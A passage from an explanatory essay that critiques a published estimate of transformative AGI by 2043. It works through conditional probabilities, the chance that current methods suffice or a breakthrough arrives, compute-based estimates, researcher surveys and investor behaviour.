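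Christiano's more fundamental objection was that making the probabilities conditional doesn't help if the forecaster requires something that success doesn't. Suppose success depends on the sum of five independent quantities, each equally likely to be above or below its average. If a forecaster requires all five to be above average, the chance is 1/32, or about 3%. But the sum is above average half the time, because a very good result in one quantity can make up for poor results in others. Very efficient algorithms could similarly make up for expensive chips.

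He withdrew part of this criticism. In the step on running costs, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did consider a wide range of efficiencies. They gave an 80% chance that AGI would need between one ten-thousandth and ten thousand times the brain's computation, and combined this range with a hardware forecast. The trade-off is therefore included within that step, but not between that step and the first one, where Sanders's definition of the algorithms also involves computation.

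The last five steps contain a different bias. They cover surprises that would delay transformative AGI, but none that would speed it up. One reader put a 20% chance on an invasion of Taiwan making transformative AGI by 2043 more likely, perhaps because governments at war would pour money into it. Another suggested a more balanced calculation:

P = T × (1 − d) + (1 − T) × r

where T is the chance of being on track if nothing extreme happens, d is the chance that an extreme event then derails progress, and r is the chance that one rescues progress that was off track. The essay's numbers give T = 1.06% and d = 62%. With r at zero, the answer is the published 0.4%. If r is 1%, it rises to 1.4%, and if r is 5%, to 5.3%. Sanders accepted that they had not allowed for such rescues and that including them gives "much higher numbers".

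Christiano was willing to trust the method anyway if it had worked on similar questions. Sanders had finished 15th among roughly 10,000 people who signed up for SciCast, a technology forecasting tournament, though most did not stay active. But the tournament's questions were mostly about outcomes months or years away, such as how efficient a solar cell would be, and Sanders advised against putting much weight on his record.

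Allyn-Feuer made a more relevant forecast in 2016. He wrote that cars able to drive themselves within a limited area would not be on sale or close to it by 2021, because driving involves so many different rare situations. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count this forecast as correct. But Waymo opened its driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020, so the forecast is at best correct about cars in wide use.

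### Two routes to algorithms in time

A better estimate of the first step has to include the possibility that nothing like the transformer needs inventing. There are two routes to having the algorithms by 2043. Either current neural network methods turn out to be enough, or they don't and a breakthrough arrives in time. The two cases can't both happen, so their probabilities add:

P(algorithms in time) = P(current methods suffice) + P(they do not) × P(breakthrough in time)

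The last probability applies only to worlds where current methods have fallen short. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current methods suffice and a 64% chance of a breakthrough if they don't. The result is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 82%

With 20% for current methods and 50% for a breakthrough, it is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that transformative AGI would need "something new, something we don't have". If they meant a breakthrough as big as the transformer, they gave current methods almost no chance of sufficing, and nearly all of their 60% was the probability that someone would invent it. Another forecaster could think an invention much less likely and still reach 60% by giving current methods a better chance.

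The columns in the table below use four breakthrough probabilities from the earlier date-based calculations. Lindy's rule gives 64% for an advance like the transformer and 50% for one like deep learning. The 26% is the chance of an advance like deep learning that is also of the right kind and leaves five years for scaling up. The 83% assumes one large advance every nine years.

| Chance that current methods suffice | Breakthrough 26% | Breakthrough 50% | Breakthrough 64% | Breakthrough 83% |
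|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26% | 50% | 64% | 83% |
| 20% | 41% | 60% | 71% | 86% |
| 50% | 63% | 75% | 82% | 92% |
| 70% | 78% | 85% | 89% | 95% |

A forecaster who gives current methods a 50% chance gets an overall estimate above 60% in every column. To get 60% or less, the forecaster can give current methods at most about 46% in the most pessimistic column and at most 20% in the 50% column.

The estimates in the columns may be too high or too low for the cases they describe. If another sixteen years of scaling and better recipes failed, that would show that the problem was harder than it looked, making a timely breakthrough less likely. But those years would probably also produce AI systems that, even without general learning, are good at research and could help find what was missing.

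### Whether current methods are enough

The final estimate depends heavily on the first number in the formula. That number depends largely on the gap between clean and messy work, which Wiblin counts among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. If agents that do well on tidy software tasks are close to being able to manage a café, current methods may well be enough.

A more numerical approach is to estimate how much computation the algorithms of a given year would need. In 2023, one forecaster put the training of transformative AI at around 10³² operations with that year's algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that C operations would be enough is

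P(C) = Φ((log₁₀ C − 32) / 3)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A budget of 10²⁹ operations gives 16%, 10³² gives 50% and 10³⁵ gives 84%.

The choice of a realistic budget is a matter of judgement. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If by 2043 a developer can spend 1,000 times what that training cost, and each dollar buys 100 times as much computation (the most that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected from hardware within 15 years), the budget would be 2 × 10³⁰ operations. That gives about a 29% chance of having the algorithms in time without a breakthrough. If many small improvements in training also cut the necessary computation a hundredfold, the chance rises to 54%. Including an even chance of a breakthrough raises the two figures to 64% and 77%.

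These numbers are only as reliable as the guess of 10³². A bell curve also gives almost no probability to the methods failing at every scale, whereas Greenblatt gave about 10% to failure even with 10⁵⁰ operations. The forecaster's "transformative AI" may also have been easier to reach than the contest's target, which was AI that can do nearly all work.

Forecasts that assume similar amounts of computation can still differ widely on timing. A simulation that assumed a median of 10³¹ operations gave a 28% chance of full automation before 2030. The forecaster who assumed ten times as many operations gave about a 2% chance of transformative AI by then.

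Researchers seem more pessimistic in surveys. In a 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The 76% is a share of people and gives little information about how unlikely each of them thought success was, so it doesn't imply that current methods have a 24% chance. If the 76% gave scaling a 40% chance and the rest gave it 70%, the average would be 47%. If the two groups instead gave it 5% and 60%, the average would be 18%.

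Also, the respondents judged scaling, which is narrower than "current methods" in the formula. Someone could doubt that larger models would be enough and still expect better training recipes to succeed. The survey took place before many programmers came to value coding agents at the end of 2025, so some respondents may have changed their minds.

### Forecasts of other events

Most published forecasts give a date or a probability for AGI as a whole, which depends on algorithms, cost, hardware and everything else. These forecasts can still set a lower limit on the probability of getting the algorithms. Someone who gives transformative AGI by 2043 a 45% chance must give the algorithms at least 45%, because AGI can't happen without them. A forecast of 10% is almost no help in estimating the chance of getting the algorithms, because the forecaster may be pessimistic about something else.

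According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, the contest judges' probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, under the same demanding definition. Even the highest of these is compatible with the essay's 60% for algorithms. The judges disagreed with the essay mainly about the total probability, for which their lowest figure was about 25 times the essay's 0.4%.

Definitions and wording can change a forecast a great deal. Another forecast of AGI by 2043 started from 24.8%, but lasting growth of 6% a year in world output would have been one way to meet its definition. AI could produce that growth while people still did much of the physical work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that in a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave a later date for machines doing AI research than for machines doing all human tasks, which is inconsistent because AI research is a human task.

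Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, took a deliberately uninformed approach in 2021. He asked what someone should expect who knew little more than that researchers had been trying to build AGI since 1956 and had not succeeded. In the simplest version, the chance of success within the next s years, after t years of failure, is

P = s / (t + s + v)

This is Lindy's rule with v extra years of imaginary failure, which represent how hard the goal looked at the start. If the chance in the first year was 1 in 300, v is 299. For the 16 years to 2043, with t = 70, the formula gives about 4%. Davidson's central estimate was higher, at 8% by 2036, because he also counted the growth in researchers and computing power. He was estimating the chance of AGI for mental work, not just of the algorithms, and the method ignores most of what AI can already do. It is a starting point for someone who has no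 other evidence, but the cases since 2023 provide a good deal of evidence.

Redwood Research judged in 2025 that most scenarios with fully automated AI research before 2028 involve a fairly large breakthrough. This judgement covers only the early scenarios, so automation may still be more likely than not to happen without a breakthrough. Suppose, for example, that AI research is fully automated before 2028 in ten of a hundred possible futures, and that seven of those ten involve a breakthrough. In another fifty, known methods achieve it later. Most of the early successes then involve a breakthrough, but known methods are enough in 53 of the hundred futures.

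Scott Alexander allows that AI may take until after 2045, also mostly for reasons other than a missing algorithm. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he lists a general worry that he is wrong about everything, a rule of thumb that dramatic things tend not to happen, and respect for thoughtful people who expect slow change. He separately considers that a worldwide shortage of computing power, from about 2028, could slow progress more than he expects if algorithmic progress has depended on computation. That would lower both numbers in the formula, since developers would have less computing power for scaling and researchers would have less for experiments.

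Alexander also describes a "diffusion gap" between the day AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the day it does half of knowledge work. The second date can be late even if the algorithms arrive early. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders interpreted the contest as requiring systems to be in large-scale use by 2043, so their total probability includes this delay, but their 60% estimate does not.

Investors' behaviour is another indirect forecast. In 2023, Sanders argued that a 10% chance of capturing a tenth of the value from doubling the world economy for ten years would be worth about $10 trillion to a company. AI companies' valuations and spending were nowhere near that, so he inferred that the people with the best information did not expect transformative AGI soon. Wiblin expects the industry to invest roughly $600 billion in 2026, which is a much bigger bet. But investment depends on expected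 profit, so an investor may expect the algorithms to arrive and still hold back because competition could drive the price of AI down to its cost.

Asked about 2053, Sanders guessed, without much thought, that the chance of transformative AGI by then was 3%. He and Allyn-Feuer had put the chance by 2100 at 41%. He pictured the probability as an S-shaped curve, with progress extremely unlikely at first, more likely in the middle, and less likely in any given year after a long delay, since such a delay would suggest that some ingredient was still missing and hard to get. He thought the extra ten years after 2043 would mainly help with building chip factories, making the algorithms efficient, collecting training data and learning from slow feedback in the real world.
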